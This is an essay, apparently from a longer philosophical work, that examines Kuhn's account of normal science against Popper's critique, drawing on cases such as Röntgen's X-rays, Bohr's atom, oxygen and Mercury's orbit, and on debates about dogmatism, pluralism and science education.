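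Bruner and Postman's experiment also differs from research in that they lengthened the exposure every time, whatever the student believed. A scientist has to decide to look again, and one who is satisfied with "six of hearts" has no reason to. But scientists can look for as long as they like and compare notes with colleagues.

It is also uncertain whether the students were resisting anything. Horner and Tung re-examined the experiment in *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn* (2011). FORRT's online catalogue of replications, in its entry *On the Perception of Incongruity*, lists their outcome as mixed and quotes their conclusion that the findings are inconsistent with resistance to incongruities. People may simply take longer to identify an unfamiliar combination of colour and shape.

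### X-rays

Kuhn's classic case of discovery by accident began in Würzburg on 8 November 1895. Wilhelm Röntgen was studying cathode rays, which appear when a high voltage drives a current through a glass tube containing very little air. He had shielded the tube, but he noticed that a chemically coated screen some distance away glowed while the current was on. Over the next seven weeks, which he spent almost entirely in his laboratory, he found that the cause of the glow travelled in straight lines from the tube, cast shadows and, unlike cathode rays, was not deflected by a magnet. By the end of December he was convinced that it was something new that resembled light.

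At least one other investigator had already seen such a glow without discovering X-rays. The British physicist William Crookes was investigating photographic plates that had fogged for no apparent reason. Many laboratories in Europe had cathode-ray equipment, so others must have been producing X-rays for some time without knowing it. Lord Kelvin at first called the discovery an elaborate hoax. Physicists had to start shielding familiar apparatus with lead and repeat earlier experiments that had not allowed for the rays.

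Röntgen was surprised because he knew the screen should have stayed dark, and in that sense the case fits Kuhn's argument. But he needed no exact prediction to notice a glow, and he was not defending a theory that ruled out X-rays. Kuhn acknowledged that accepted theory did not rule them out, and that physicists had several competing ideas about what cathode rays were. He argued that the discovery violated expectations built into the design and use of standard equipment. The case shows that well-equipped routine work can produce surprises, but it gives little support to the idea that loyalty to a theory helps people notice them.

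Standard procedures can also conceal a new phenomenon. In the 1770s chemists tested the "goodness" of air by mixing two volumes of it with one of nitric oxide over water and measuring how much gas remained. Ordinary air left about one volume, and they expected any other gas to leave more. When Joseph Priestley and Lavoisier tested the gas now called oxygen, it also left about one volume, so both identified it as a kind of air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. In the 1930s chemists who bombarded uranium with neutrons expected to make elements about as heavy as uranium, so they looked mainly for those. They investigated the reaction for almost five years before Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported that it seemed to produce barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium and forms when the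 uranium nucleus splits in two.

### Bohr's atom

Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom was a better example for Kuhn, because that revolution began with a calculation. In 1911 Ernest Rutherford had proposed that an atom consists of electrons around a tiny, heavy nucleus. According to the accepted theory of electromagnetism, circling electrons should radiate away their energy, and the atom should collapse. Lakatos thought Bohr started from this conflict. If Lakatos was right, Bohr worked as Popper recommended, by attacking a contradiction between two well-tested parts of physics.

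Kuhn, who had studied the episode with the historian John Heilbron, disagreed. He writes in *Reflections on My Critics* that the conflict was not new in 1911, since most older models of the atom had it too. Bohr began with what Kuhn called an entirely normal puzzle. Bohr set out to improve the approximations in a paper by the physicist C. G. Darwin on the energy that charged particles lose when they pass through matter.

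While doing so he discovered, to his surprise, that Rutherford's atom was mechanically unstable as well. Even if the electrons did not radiate, the ordinary laws of motion would not keep them in place. To fix this, he borrowed an idea from Max Planck, who in 1900 had supposed that certain energies come only in fixed amounts. Bohr then saw that this change might explain why chemical properties recur in the periodic table, which he had not been trying to explain either. He began thinking about the light that atoms give off only later, when he came across Johann Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen while trying to reconcile his model with J. W. Nicholson's. His explanation of that formula became the most famous result of his 1913 paper.

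If Kuhn's history is correct, an ordinary puzzle led to a revolution in physics, but that doesn't show that resistance to change made the revolution possible. Rutherford's model was only about two years old, and Bohr was willing to depart from ordinary mechanics as soon as he ran into trouble. Kuhn also conceded that Bohr could not have stabilised the atom in this way without knowing of the crisis that Planck's work had already caused. Bohr looked closely at the atom because of the puzzle, but he relied on the work of people who had questioned the foundations of physics to repair it.

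Kuhn thought the years after 1913 were the clearest example he knew of the creative role of normal science and crisis. Planck's idea contradicted the rest of physics, but most physicists learned to live with the contradiction and made discoveries at an extraordinary rate. From 1922 their successes made three unsolved problems stand out. They could not explain the helium atom, the way some spectral lines split in a magnetic field, or dispersion, the way matter bends light of different colours by different amounts. Work on dispersion and the split lines led within about three years to matrix mechanics, the first version of modern quantum theory.

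A second version, wave mechanics, soon arrived by a different route. Einstein had refused for more than a decade to accept the contradiction that his colleagues tolerated. Kuhn admitted that without this refusal the new theory would not have appeared when and as it did. He added that Einstein had tied his discontent to concrete technical puzzles, and that routine research helped here too. In 1922 Arthur Compton's work on the scattering of X-rays persuaded many physicists that light can behave like a stream of particles. This prepared them to consider Louis de Broglie's proposal that matter can behave like a wave. The episode supports the value of detailed puzzle-solving, but a persistent critic also saw something important that the puzzle-solvers had put aside.

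### The comparison with philosophy and the arts

Kuhn argued that normal science does better than constant criticism by comparing it with fields where criticism was constant, such as philosophy, the arts, and sciences that had not yet acquired a paradigm. The preface to *Structure* traces the comparison to 1958–59, which Kuhn spent at a research centre in California, mostly among social scientists. He was struck by how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that natural scientists had better answers to such questions, but astronomers and chemists seldom argued about them. Trying to explain the difference led him to the idea of a paradigm.

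In *Reflections on My Critics*, Kuhn used the word "proto-sciences" for fields such as chemistry and electricity before the mid-eighteenth century and many of the social sciences of his own time. People in these fields make testable claims, and they criticise one another incessantly and keep trying to start afresh, much as Popper thought scientists should. Yet Kuhn thought they produce no more clear-cut progress than philosophers and artists do. This was the background to his remark that a field becomes a science when it abandons critical discourse. He took Popper to want science to become like philosophy again, and suspected that if it did, Popper "would then admire it less".

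The comparison shows that criticism alone is not enough for the kind of progress found in physics, but not that criticism held the other fields back. Physicists can often isolate a few quantities and measure them repeatedly, which sociologists can rarely do. Artists may not be trying to make that kind of progress. In the last chapter of *Structure*, Kuhn himself asked whether a field makes progress because it is a science or counts as a science because it makes progress.

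Agreement may also be a result of success. Electricians stopped arguing about fundamentals after Franklin had explained the Leyden jar, and they would have gained little by agreeing on a worse theory ten years earlier. Kuhn accepted this, and warned social scientists that they would misunderstand him if they tried to improve their field by legislating agreement before turning to puzzles. Schindler quotes a similar remark, that normal science is possible "only with very special boxes", meaning that not every set of ideas can support it.

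Kuhn's discussion of astrology in his 1965 London paper suggests that a set of ideas suits this kind of research when researchers can learn from a failed prediction where to look for the problem. Astrologers made predictions that could fail, and often did. But so many things might have caused a failure, including an error of a few minutes in a client's time of birth, that nobody could learn from it how to improve the theory. An astronomer whose prediction failed could check particular measurements or adjust a particular orbit. Greater loyalty to astrology would not have given astrologers anything so specific to work on.

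### Precision or protection?

Kuhn's argument combines three claims that need separate support: that normal science exposes anomalies, that it does so better than any alternative, and that it does so because scientists protect their theory.

There is good evidence that normal science exposes anomalies. Le Verrier found the unexplained motion of Mercury while applying Newton's theory. The search for the ether and the early quantum theory of the atom both ended in problems that nobody could have stated clearly at the start. Kuhn also noted that several laboratories often make the same discovery at about the same time, as one would expect if shared work had led to it. But the process can be slow. Astronomers adjusted Ptolemy's system for well over a thousand years, removing one discrepancy only to find another, before Copernicus replaced it. Kuhn attributed the delay partly to interruptions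 in the tradition and the lack of printing.

The evidence that normal science does this better than any alternative is much weaker. A fair test would compare two communities with similar instruments and problems, one devoted to a single paradigm and the other divided among rivals. Kuhn instead compared mature sciences with immature ones, which differ in many other ways. One of his main examples of discovery, the Leyden jar, also came from a field without a paradigm. Its inventors were following the speculative theory that electricity is a fluid, which many of their colleagues rejected. Feyerabend argued that scientists can find some anomalies only with the help of a rival theory. We cannot tell from hand-picked cases how common either pattern is, but statistical studies of innovation may help.

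It is even harder to show that protecting a theory is what exposes its faults. Someone who believes a precise theory and someone who hopes to refute it can derive the same prediction from it, and either can see when a measurement disagrees. Many physicists wanted to calculate and measure the muon's magnetism as exactly as possible partly because they hoped it would reveal particles missing from the standard model.

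Priestley and Lavoisier provide an even closer comparison, since they studied the same gas with the same test. Priestley accepted the theory that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, and to the end of his life he described the gas as air with its phlogiston removed. Lavoisier already doubted the theory. In 1772 he had deposited a sealed note with the French Academy recording his view that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere. Kuhn himself thought that this earlier awareness of trouble helped Lavoisier see a new gas where Priestley could not, so in this case commitment to the ruling theory hindered discovery.

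Scientists can also find discrepancies by comparing experiments with one another. Bokulich and Bocchi describe how the Berkeley physicist Raymond Birge reviewed measurements of the speed of light in 1929. One method had given 299,796 ± 4 kilometres per second and another 299,700 ± 30. A third group had reported 299,710, but Birge reworked their data and obtained 299,790. He relied on theory to know that the three methods measured the same quantity, but he did not have to shield any theory from criticism.

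Scientists also do not need to share a belief to do exact work together. In *Reflections on My Critics*, Kuhn noted that chemists in the early nineteenth century used the rules of combining weights from John Dalton's atomic theory while disagreeing about whether atoms existed. Mayo (1996) recasts normal science as "normal testing", a description that suits such cases. If she is right, scientists learn from normal research because their tests are good at detecting particular errors, and they could run the same tests without committing to the whole paradigm.

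Kuhn could reply that the precision would not exist without the commitment. Few people will spend years on an instrument or a calculation unless they expect the theory behind it to make the effort worthwhile. This is a good argument for using a theory for a long time, but a weaker one for protecting it from doubt, because people can keep working with a theory they suspect is false, as Clairaut did with Newton's.

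## Why did Popper call normal science a danger?

Popper accepted that scientists do the kind of work Kuhn described. In *Normal Science and its Dangers* (1970), he called Kuhn's criticism of his views the most interesting he had met so far. He thought Kuhn had drawn the distinction between normal and extraordinary science too sharply, but he considered it very important and admitted that he had been "only dimly aware" of it.

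Popper also thought Kuhn had missed a point on which they agreed. The first edition of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* opens with Popper's remark that a physicist, unlike a philosopher, can go straight to the heart of a problem, because an existing structure of accepted doctrine shows which problems are open. Kuhn had quoted the next passage with disapproval. Popper remarked that nobody reads a book without definite expectations, and that Kuhn had picked out what he expected to find.

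Popper disliked the normal scientist's attitude. He described a "not-too-critical professional" who accepts the ruling dogma, has no wish to challenge it, and adopts a revolutionary theory only when almost everyone else is ready to. This doesn't quite match Kuhn's definition of normal science, which describes a kind of research that people can do without having that attitude, as Clairaut did.

### The badly taught scientist

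Popper thought the normal scientist was "a person one ought to be sorry for". Such a scientist is content to apply a technique without having asked for the reasons behind it. Popper thought this was especially common in quantum mechanics. He called this person an applied scientist, as opposed to a pure one, and blamed teachers who teach dogmatically instead of encouraging critical thinking.

Popper's evidence was a conversation in about 1933 with his friend Philipp Frank, a physicist and philosopher. Frank complained that most of his engineering students only wanted to know the facts. They were uneasy about disputed hypotheses, which they could not apply with a good conscience. Popper saw a great danger to science, and even to civilisation, if this attitude became normal among scientists. He saw the same danger in growing specialisation.

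Kuhn's account of scientific training gave Popper much to object to. In the closing chapters of *Structure*, Kuhn wrote that students of history, philosophy and the social sciences read original works as well as textbooks, so they keep meeting rival solutions to the same problem and have to judge between them. Science students rely mainly on textbooks until they begin their own research, in the third or fourth year of graduate work. Kuhn saw no need for them to read Newton or Schrödinger, because a textbook gives them the same results more briefly and exactly. He called this education narrow and rigid, probably more so than any other except perhaps orthodox theology. Watkins used that comparison against him.

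Science textbooks also teach a false history. Those of Kuhn's day usually credited Robert Boyle, a seventeenth-century chemist, with the definition of a chemical element. Boyle had paraphrased a traditional definition to argue that elements do not exist. Kuhn thought this mistake trivial, but many such distortions together make earlier scientists seem to have worked on today's problems, which hides the revolutions in between. He thought there were good reasons for textbooks to mislead students like this, since people can use a theory without knowing how their profession came to accept it. He admitted that this might remind readers of George Orwell's *1984*, in which the authorities rewrite the past, and called the comparison "not altogether inappropriate".

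Kuhn defended the training on the grounds that it prepares students almost perfectly for solving puzzles, and also for bringing about crises, because people with firm expectations notice when something has gone wrong. He conceded that it is not well designed to produce people who find fresh approaches. He thought the community could tolerate this as long as somebody found one, usually a young scientist or a newcomer to the field. But if the innovators are mostly people the training has had little time to shape, a field has to keep admitting such people and listening to them, and a rigid education does not help it do either.

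Kuhn rejected the comparison with applied science. Engineers often have to take on a problem because somebody urgently needs a solution, whether or not the tools for it exist, while scientists doing normal research can choose problems that look solvable. These problems are still not easy, as Euler and d'Alembert found with the Moon's apogee. All this is right, but it does not answer Popper. He worried about people who apply a theory without asking for reasons, and they can work through a difficult calculation without asking for any.

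Kuhn thought that opposing specialisation had always been futile. Mathematics and astronomy were already too technical for outsiders in antiquity. Mechanics became so after Galileo and Newton, and electricity after Coulomb and Poisson. Since fields generally acquired a closed group of specialists as they matured, Kuhn concluded that anyone who opposed specialisation would also have to oppose science.

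Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, argues in *Thomas Kuhn, Normal Science, and Education* (2024) that teachers can make science education less dogmatic while still giving students the professional training they need. He thinks physics education already includes a surprising amount of pluralism, meaning that students learn more than one system. Physics students commonly learn Newton's mechanics, relativity and quantum mechanics, which contradict one another, and they learn where to use each. In *Kuhn and Feyerabend on pluralism, education and history* (2025), Chang proposed going further by teaching in a way that brings different systems into productive contact.

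The physics example shows that someone can master a theory while knowing that it is not strictly true, so Kuhn's puzzle-solvers do not need to believe their theory. It is a weaker answer to Popper's demand for critical thinking, because students usually learn the limits of Newton's theory from a textbook, which gives them little practice in looking for limits that nobody has found.

Neither Popper nor Kuhn had good evidence about education, because neither compared scientists from the same field who had trained in different ways. Popper relied on a friend's complaint about engineers, and Kuhn on a contrast between whole disciplines. Bad teaching is irrelevant to Kuhn's point that applying a theory is hard, since it is just as hard for a critical scientist. But it could matter to his claim that normal science exposes anomalies. Kuhn assumed that a rigidly trained scientist who gets an unexpected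 result will see that something is wrong, but a scientist who has never asked why a technique works may not be able to identify the problem.

### Is normal science normal?

Popper also argued that Kuhn had the history wrong. He wrote that few if any of the scientists recorded by history were normal in Kuhn's sense. Charles Darwin was hardly a revolutionary before he published *The Origin of Species*, yet his account of the voyage of the *Beagle* is full of new and fundamental problems and competing guesses about how to solve them. Hardly any science is less revolutionary than descriptive botany, but botanists constantly face real problems about where plants grow, how species differ, and which diseases attack them, and these problems lead them to experiments and to the theory of how plants work. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann followed James Clerk Maxwell and made no major revolution,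 but he fought the prevailing fashion in physics on the Continent. Popper concluded that there are many gradations between the normal and the extraordinary scientist.

These examples are weaker than they look, because historians mostly record scientists who did something unusual. Their books would contain few ordinary puzzle-solvers even if nearly all scientists were of that kind. The example of the botanists may well support Kuhn, since a botanist who cannot work out why an orchid grows only on chalk does not begin to doubt botany. Popper took "puzzle" to mean a problem that is not very serious or deep, which is not what Kuhn meant. Popper partly saw this himself, remarking that perhaps Kuhn called a puzzle what Popper would call a problem. The gradations are real, but they don't make the distinction useless.

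Popper allowed that Kuhn's scheme fits astronomy fairly well, but the theory of matter gave him a better case against it. Since antiquity, at least three kinds of theory had competed: that matter is continuous, that it consists of atoms, and that it somehow combines the two. For a time, the physicist Ernst Mach's view that matter is not a scientific concept at all was also in contention. According to Popper, the supporters of these theories had argued constantly and fruitfully. He thought biology since Darwin and Louis Pasteur did not fit Kuhn's scheme either.

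Kuhn accepted the description of what had happened but denied that it counted against him. He replied that one must first ask for whom an episode was normal or revolutionary. The discovery of oxygen was a revolution for chemists, who had to change their theory of burning, but for most mathematical astronomers oxygen was just another gas. The discovery of neon was not a revolution even for chemists, because the discovery of helium had already led them to the idea of an inert gas and to a column for it in the periodic table.

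The community that matters to Kuhn is a group of specialists who have similar training and know one another's work. It may have a hundred members or fewer, and its boundaries need not match those of a subject such as chemistry. Kuhn said that if he were writing *Structure* again, he would begin with such groups. He argued that no such group was responsible for the theory of matter until the twentieth century. Before then, different specialties used theories of matter as tools, and they could choose different theories while each carried on its own normal science.

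This is a reasonable answer to Popper's example, but Kuhn made it hard to check. He listed relative unanimity of professional judgement as one mark of a specialist community. A historian who uses that mark to identify communities will find that their members mostly agree, because any group whose members don't will have been classed as rival schools. Kuhn admitted that he often did not know whether a development was normal or revolutionary, and that historians had studied few episodes closely enough to tell.

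This answer also narrows Kuhn's claim. If groups of a hundred specialists can do normal science with different theories of matter, scientists may need a paradigm, but a whole field may not need to share one. Chang (2024), in *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*, calls Kuhn's reply disappointing because it barely addresses the historical evidence that rival theories can coexist for a long time. Chang cites the long competition between particle and wave theories of light, each of which produced a good deal of knowledge, and five systems of atomic chemistry that competed in the nineteenth century.

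Chang is a little hard on Kuhn, who did discuss nineteenth-century chemists and their disagreement about atoms. The optical example is also debatable, since most physicists accepted the wave theory of light for much of the nineteenth century, before Einstein revived the idea of light particles in 1905. But Kuhn does not explain in his reply why a field could not support two long-lived traditions.

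Feyerabend, whom Chang quotes, added that separate communities may do their most important work when they come into conflict. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists had three incompatible approaches, based on mechanics, the theory of heat and electromagnetism. The conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's electromagnetism led to special relativity.

Two other contributors to the London volume disagreed about whether anyone could settle the matter. Margaret Masterman, who worked in computer science at the Cambridge Language Research Unit, called the existence of normal science a "crashingly obvious fact" to anyone who does actual research. The historian L. Pearce Williams replied that nobody knew. Michael Faraday's diary, notes and letters show that he was testing fundamental hypotheses about matter and force from 1821 onwards, yet his published papers on electricity from the 1830s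 look like perfect puzzle-solving, each step following from the last. Williams wondered how many scientists who look normal in print were revolutionaries at heart.

Williams also had a counterexample for Popper's followers. Between 1870 and 1900, researchers who studied spectra mostly mapped the light of the elements more and more precisely and hardly tried to refute anything. He concluded that the history of science could not yet support either philosophy. His caution seems right for a claim about what most scientists are like. Kuhn's case for patience with a new theory does not rest on that claim, but his argument that normal science is the best way to find anomalies depends on history. If fields with lasting rival paradigms advanced just as well, Kuhn could not say that research under a single paradigm is best.

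### The myth of the framework

Popper believed that Kuhn's position rested more on logic than on history. He took Kuhn to hold that people can argue rationally only if they already agree on fundamentals, so scientists must share a framework of assumptions and cannot critically discuss the framework itself. Popper called this view the myth of the framework, and considered it a form of relativism and the main support of irrationalism in his time.

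Popper granted that we are always prisoners of our theories, expectations and language, but only in a "Pickwickian" (not literal) sense, because we can break out at any time if we try. We then find ourselves in a better and roomier framework, and we can break out of that too. Discussion between people from different frameworks is difficult, but Popper thought no kind of discussion was more fruitful. The myth, he wrote, "simply exaggerates a difficulty into an impossibility". Even languages as different as English and Hopi can be translated, and many Hopi speakers have mastered English.

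His scientific example was the change from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's. Physicists can compare the two in detail. In Newton's theory, matter of density ρ produces a gravitational potential Φ according to Poisson's equation,

∇²Φ = 4πGρ,

where G is the gravitational constant and ∇² measures how the potential at a point differs from its average nearby. Einstein's equations reduce to this one when gravity is weak and bodies move slowly, so his theory explains why Newton's worked so well. Physicists can also compare the theories where they disagree. Newtonian astronomers had measured Mercury's unexplained motion themselves, and they did not need to accept relativity to see that Einstein had accounted for it.

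Kuhn replied that he had never believed communication between frameworks breaks down completely. It is partial, and people can improve it with enough patience. He was astonished that Popper thought Kuhn contradicted himself by using logical arguments. Scientists choosing between theories do use logic, along with good reasons such as accuracy, scope and simplicity. But they may weigh these reasons differently, so a logical argument need not force everyone to accept its conclusion. Kuhn acknowledged that his own rhetoric had helped to mislead his critics, since *Structure* had called the move to a new paradigm a "conversion experience that cannot be forced".

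Popper agreed that scientists always work within a framework. Kuhn replied that, if so, the framework's hold on their minds cannot come only from bad teaching. He also thought it nearly a contradiction to say that scientists need a framework to do research but can drop it whenever they like.

The point about teaching is sound, but there is no contradiction, because scientists can need some framework without needing a particular one. In the same way, a speaker needs a language but can switch to a new one. Popper had said that a scientist who leaves one framework always enters another. He was wrong, though, that scientists can do this "at any time". A physicist may need years to learn a new theory well enough to do research with it, and somebody has to invent the theory first. Nobody had done so when Le Verrier was puzzling over Mercury.

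Kuhn also thought Popper had drawn the wrong lesson from Hopi speakers who master English. They show that people can learn a second language, but translating between languages is a different task and requires compromises. Scientists who change theories often keep the old words but use them for different things. Chemists counted alloys as compounds before John Dalton's atomic theory and as mixtures afterwards. Someone who called brass a compound could cite it against the law that elements combine in fixed proportions, since the proportion of zinc in brass varies. A follower of Dalton could agree with every measurement and still deny that brass refuted the theory, because the law doesn't apply to mixtures.

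Even so, they could find out why they disagreed, and Kuhn never denied it. In the 1969 postscript to *Structure*, he advised people in this position to identify the words that cause trouble and use the ordinary language they share to explain them. This comes close to the critical discussion Popper wanted, though Kuhn did not think it guaranteed agreement.

Popper's biggest mistake was claiming that all of Kuhn's arguments depend on the impossibility of rational discussion between frameworks. Newton's theory would have been hard to apply to the Moon even if its supporters and opponents could discuss it easily. A precise prediction reveals a small discrepancy whether or not anyone can translate the prediction into a rival theory's terms. Kuhn objected to constant debate about fundamentals because he thought it was seldom productive, not because he thought it was impossible.

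Kuhn had applied this view to the physicist David Bohm, who rejected the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics. Kuhn told Feyerabend that he shared Bohm's discontent. But he thought Bohm was almost certain to fail by focusing only on that discontent, because nobody was likely to resolve the theory's paradoxes without connecting them to a concrete technical puzzle. Kuhn would have had no reason to share the discontent if he had thought frameworks were immune to criticism.

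### From what scientists do to what they should do

Popper ended his essay by saying he was surprised and disappointed that anyone would look to sociology, psychology or history to learn the aims of science. He wrote that sociology and psychology are full of fashions and uncontrolled dogmas compared with physics. He added that anyone who wanted to ask a sociologist what normal science is would first have to choose between a normal and an extraordinary one.

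Kuhn answered that he relied on sociologists' theories no more than Popper did. He said they both relied on observations of how scientists behave, and that Popper's books are full of historical examples. On this matter Kuhn called himself "an unrepentant Popperian".

Before *Structure* came out, Feyerabend wrote Kuhn long letters about a draft. In one of them, which Chang quotes, he called the draft "ideology covered up as history". He thought Kuhn wanted readers to conclude that scientists should work under one paradigm, but made this seem to emerge from the facts instead of arguing for it.

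The ambiguity had practical effects. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend reported that several social scientists had told him they now knew how to turn their field into a science by restricting criticism, reducing the number of general theories to one, and making that theory their paradigm.

Kuhn replied that his remarks were both descriptions and prescriptions, and set out how he got from the former to the latter:

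1. Scientists behave in certain ways.
2. Those ways of behaving have functions that are essential to the success of science.
3. No other way of behaving that would serve similar functions is available.
4. Therefore scientists should behave essentially as they do, if they want to improve scientific knowledge.

The form of this argument is valid. Kuhn's conclusion applies only to people who already have a certain aim, so Feyerabend's objection that "is" does not imply "ought" fails. A doctor reasons the same way in telling a patient who wants to recover to take the only drug that works. Kuhn also admitted that his reasoning is circular, because his theory explains why scientists behave as they do and their behaviour is his evidence for the theory. He said the circle is harmless because the theory had also guided new research on cases he had not started from. This is a fair defence as long as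 those cases could have turned out differently.

Masterman's argument was shorter. She assumed that scientists ought to do science the way they actually do it, because if science could not correct itself from within, philosophers would certainly not manage to correct it from outside. Even if she was right about philosophers, it does not follow that every habit of successful scientists helps them. Before the 1860s surgeons seldom washed their hands before operating, and many of their patients recovered anyway. Kuhn therefore needed his second step, the claim that the behaviour has an essential function. He had good evidence of this for narrow and exact research, but much less for reluctance to question the theory.

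The aim in the conclusion also needs defining. Feyerabend complained that Kuhn's account of normal science fits organised crime equally well, except that criminals know they want money. Kuhn's answer was that scientists want to solve more problems about nature, and to solve them more precisely. Popper wanted theories that come closer to the truth, but Kuhn didn't think anyone could make sense of the idea that one whole theory is closer to the truth than another. Someone with Popper's aim could accept all of Kuhn's history and still recommend more criticism, because a field can go on solving puzzles for a long time with a false theory.

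Kuhn's argument also leaves open whether normal science endangers civilisation, as Popper feared. Kuhn wrote that he did not share this fear, and that explaining why an enterprise works is neither to approve nor to disapprove of it. But his recommendation holds only if the goal is to improve scientific knowledge, so it cannot settle whether the training that best serves that goal is good for the students or their society.

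Kuhn limited his advice to mature fields. He thought a field became mature when it had a theory that met four conditions:

- It yields concrete predictions about some range of natural phenomena, which is Popper's own test for a science.
- For some interesting part of that range, the predictions consistently succeed.
- The theory explains why the methods of prediction work as well as they do, and suggests how to improve them.
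- Improving them is difficult enough to challenge very able people.

Ptolemy's astronomy met the second condition, because it always predicted the planets' positions within known limits of error. Astrology did not, because astrologers could not tell in advance which of their predictions would succeed. Kuhn thought Popper's policy of constant criticism was the best available for fields that do not meet the conditions. The social scientists who spoke to Feyerabend were therefore following advice that Kuhn had not given them.

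For mature fields, the most doubtful step is the third, that nothing else would serve as well. Chang proposes an alternative he calls tolerant pluralism, in which several communities in a field each work under their own paradigm and none may suppress the others. Scientists in each community could take their theory for granted, train students in it and pursue its puzzles in as much detail as Kuhn wanted. Each community would need protection and some independence to do this, but it would not need a monopoly on the field.

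If this arrangement works, Kuhn's premises show at most that every scientist needs a paradigm, and Popper was right to object to the long rule of a single one. The practical difficulty is that a field has limited people and money. Chang acknowledges that somebody would have to divide these resources, and thinks a democracy can do this imperfectly but reasonably. A specialty of a hundred people might struggle to support two sets of expensive instruments, though rival groups can often share a telescope or an accelerator while disagreeing about what it detects.

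## If both men allowed some dogmatism, where did they differ?

Popper accused Kuhn of wanting a dogma to rule science for long periods, but in the same essay he wrote that he had always stressed the need for some dogmatism. Kuhn had put "dogma" in the title of a 1961 paper, then went to some trouble to drop the word. Their disagreement is easier to see in what each man wanted scientists to do than in their use of the word.

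### Popper's case for some dogmatism

Popper defended dogmatism long before he read Kuhn. In *Was ist Dialektik?*, the German version of his paper "What is Dialectic?", Popper (1940) described how human thought develops by trial and error. Some people cling to a theory as long as possible, and would rather perish with it than give it up, while others fight it once they have found its weaknesses. In a footnote, he added that the clinging matters because people who gave up a theory too early would never find out how strong it was, and would miss events that only the theory could have led them to look for.

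Zuzana Parusniková, in *Popperův flirt s dogmatismem* ("Popper's Flirt with Dogmatism"), collects several later statements of the same kind. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper wrote that a critical attitude needs dogmatically held theories and beliefs as its raw material. In *Objective Knowledge*, he wrote that somebody has to defend a theory, or scientists might abandon it before it had contributed anything to science, and he made similar remarks in his autobiography. In *Normal Science and its Dangers*, he told Kuhn that scientists who surrender to every objection will never learn "where the real power of our theories lies".

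Of the two arguments in these passages, the one about raw material is weak, because people can criticise a guess that nobody holds dogmatically. A mathematician can look for counterexamples to a conjecture without believing it. The argument about a theory's power is much better, and it is close to Kuhn's case for patience. If mathematicians had accepted Clairaut's verdict of 1747 that Newton's law could not explain the motion of the Moon's apogee, they would not have learned that it could.

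In "The Rationality of Scientific Revolutions", a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1973 and published in 1975, Popper argued that scientists should defend old theories tenaciously against new ones, because a new theory that meets no resistance never has to show how much it can explain. But he called intolerant dogmatism one of the main obstacles to science, and said that scientists should systematically look for alternatives to the theory they accept. He also said they should worry whenever a dominant theory has no serious rival. Kuhn thought that the dominant theory in a mature science usually has no serious rival, and this did not worry him.

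### Defending a theory without shielding it

Popper's remarks seem to conflict with *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. Its highest rule is that the other rules of scientific procedure must not protect any statement from falsification. Parusniková argues that Popper cannot hold this rule and also recommend a period of protection. He summed up the growth of knowledge in a simple scheme:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

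Scientists start with a problem (P₁), propose a tentative theory (TT), try to eliminate its errors (EE), and arrive at a new problem (P₂). Parusniková points out that if Popper meant what he wrote about dogmatism, he should have added a step for dogmatic defence (dd):

P₁ → TT → (dd) → EE → P₂

She then asks how long this step should last, and who decides that a theory has had enough time. Popper gave no measure. She thinks that to find one, he would have had to study the psychology of researchers and the interests of their institutions, which is much closer to Kuhn's approach than to his own.

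Parusniková is right that Popper gave no measure, but the contradiction is less serious than she suggests. Popper's rule forbids scientists to put a theory beyond the reach of tests, but it does not oblige them to blame the theory whenever a test goes wrong. In the *Logic*, he allowed them to add an auxiliary assumption after a failed prediction, provided that it made the whole system easier to test. She finds it inconsistent that he approved of how astronomers rescued Newton's theory when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit. But the rescue met his condition because they proposed a new planet and could point a telescope at the place where it should be, whereas blaming an undetectable force would have broken the rule.

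The *Logic* contains a rule in favour of established theories. Once a hypothesis has passed tests and "proved its mettle", scientists may not drop it without a good reason, such as the falsification of one of its consequences. Popper also wrote that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, because a scientist can always say that the experiment was unreliable or that the discrepancy will disappear as understanding improves. But he thought a scientist who always responded this way had the opposite of a critical attitude.

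In an interview with the broadcaster Bryan Magee, published in 1971, Popper said that scientists who have refuted a theory but have nothing to replace it with should keep using it, knowing that something is wrong with it. The failure becomes an open problem, and they know in advance that a better theory must explain it. *Persisting with a refuted theory* (2014), a post on a blog about Popper's philosophy, reprints his answer. Astronomers treated Mercury in much this way between 1859 and 1915. They kept calculating with Newton's theory, knowing that any successor would have to account for the missing 43 arcseconds.

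The same post reports a suggestion by Popper's former student William Bartley that there is no need to call this dogmatism. Scientists can admit that the evidence has made a theory problematic and still work on it, in case they can solve the problem. Bartley's suggestion seems right, and Popper's use of the word made his position look more paradoxical than it was. If dogmatism means keeping a theory without treating it as open to rejection, then Popper mostly defended tenacity, the willingness to go on developing a theory despite its known difficulties.

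Schindler's better objection is that Popper's concession does not solve Duhem's problem. It permits scientists to hold on to a theory for a time, but does not help them judge whether the theory or an auxiliary assumption is at fault. Popper's condition about testability helps only with the next step, by limiting which repairs they may try. Schindler also repeats Lakatos's remark that Popper's comments on dogmatism were "a reluctant admission of an undigested anomaly" in his philosophy. The anomaly may have been undigested, but the admission was hardly reluctant, since Popper repeated it for more than thirty years.

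### Did Kuhn think that scientists are dogmatic?

Many philosophers who sympathise with Kuhn think that he allowed some dogmatism in science and considered it useful. K. Brad Wray, in *Kuhn's Intellectual Path* (2021), writes that Kuhn found scientists "rather dogmatic, uncritically accepting the theory they were taught". On this reading, scientists succeed because dogmatism gives them the determination to make nature fit the theory. Pablo Melogno (2024) argues that normal science depends on conservative thinking and on suppressing criticism. Several standard textbooks present much the same view.

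Schindler rejects this reading. He notes that "dogma" and related words occur only twice in *Structure*, once about ancient Greek science and once about theology. His main argument, given earlier, is that past success and the lack of a better theory justify scientists in keeping a paradigm despite its flaws. While that justification lasts, they have no good reason to criticise the paradigm in order to abandon it, so nothing Kuhn described requires them to be dogmatic.

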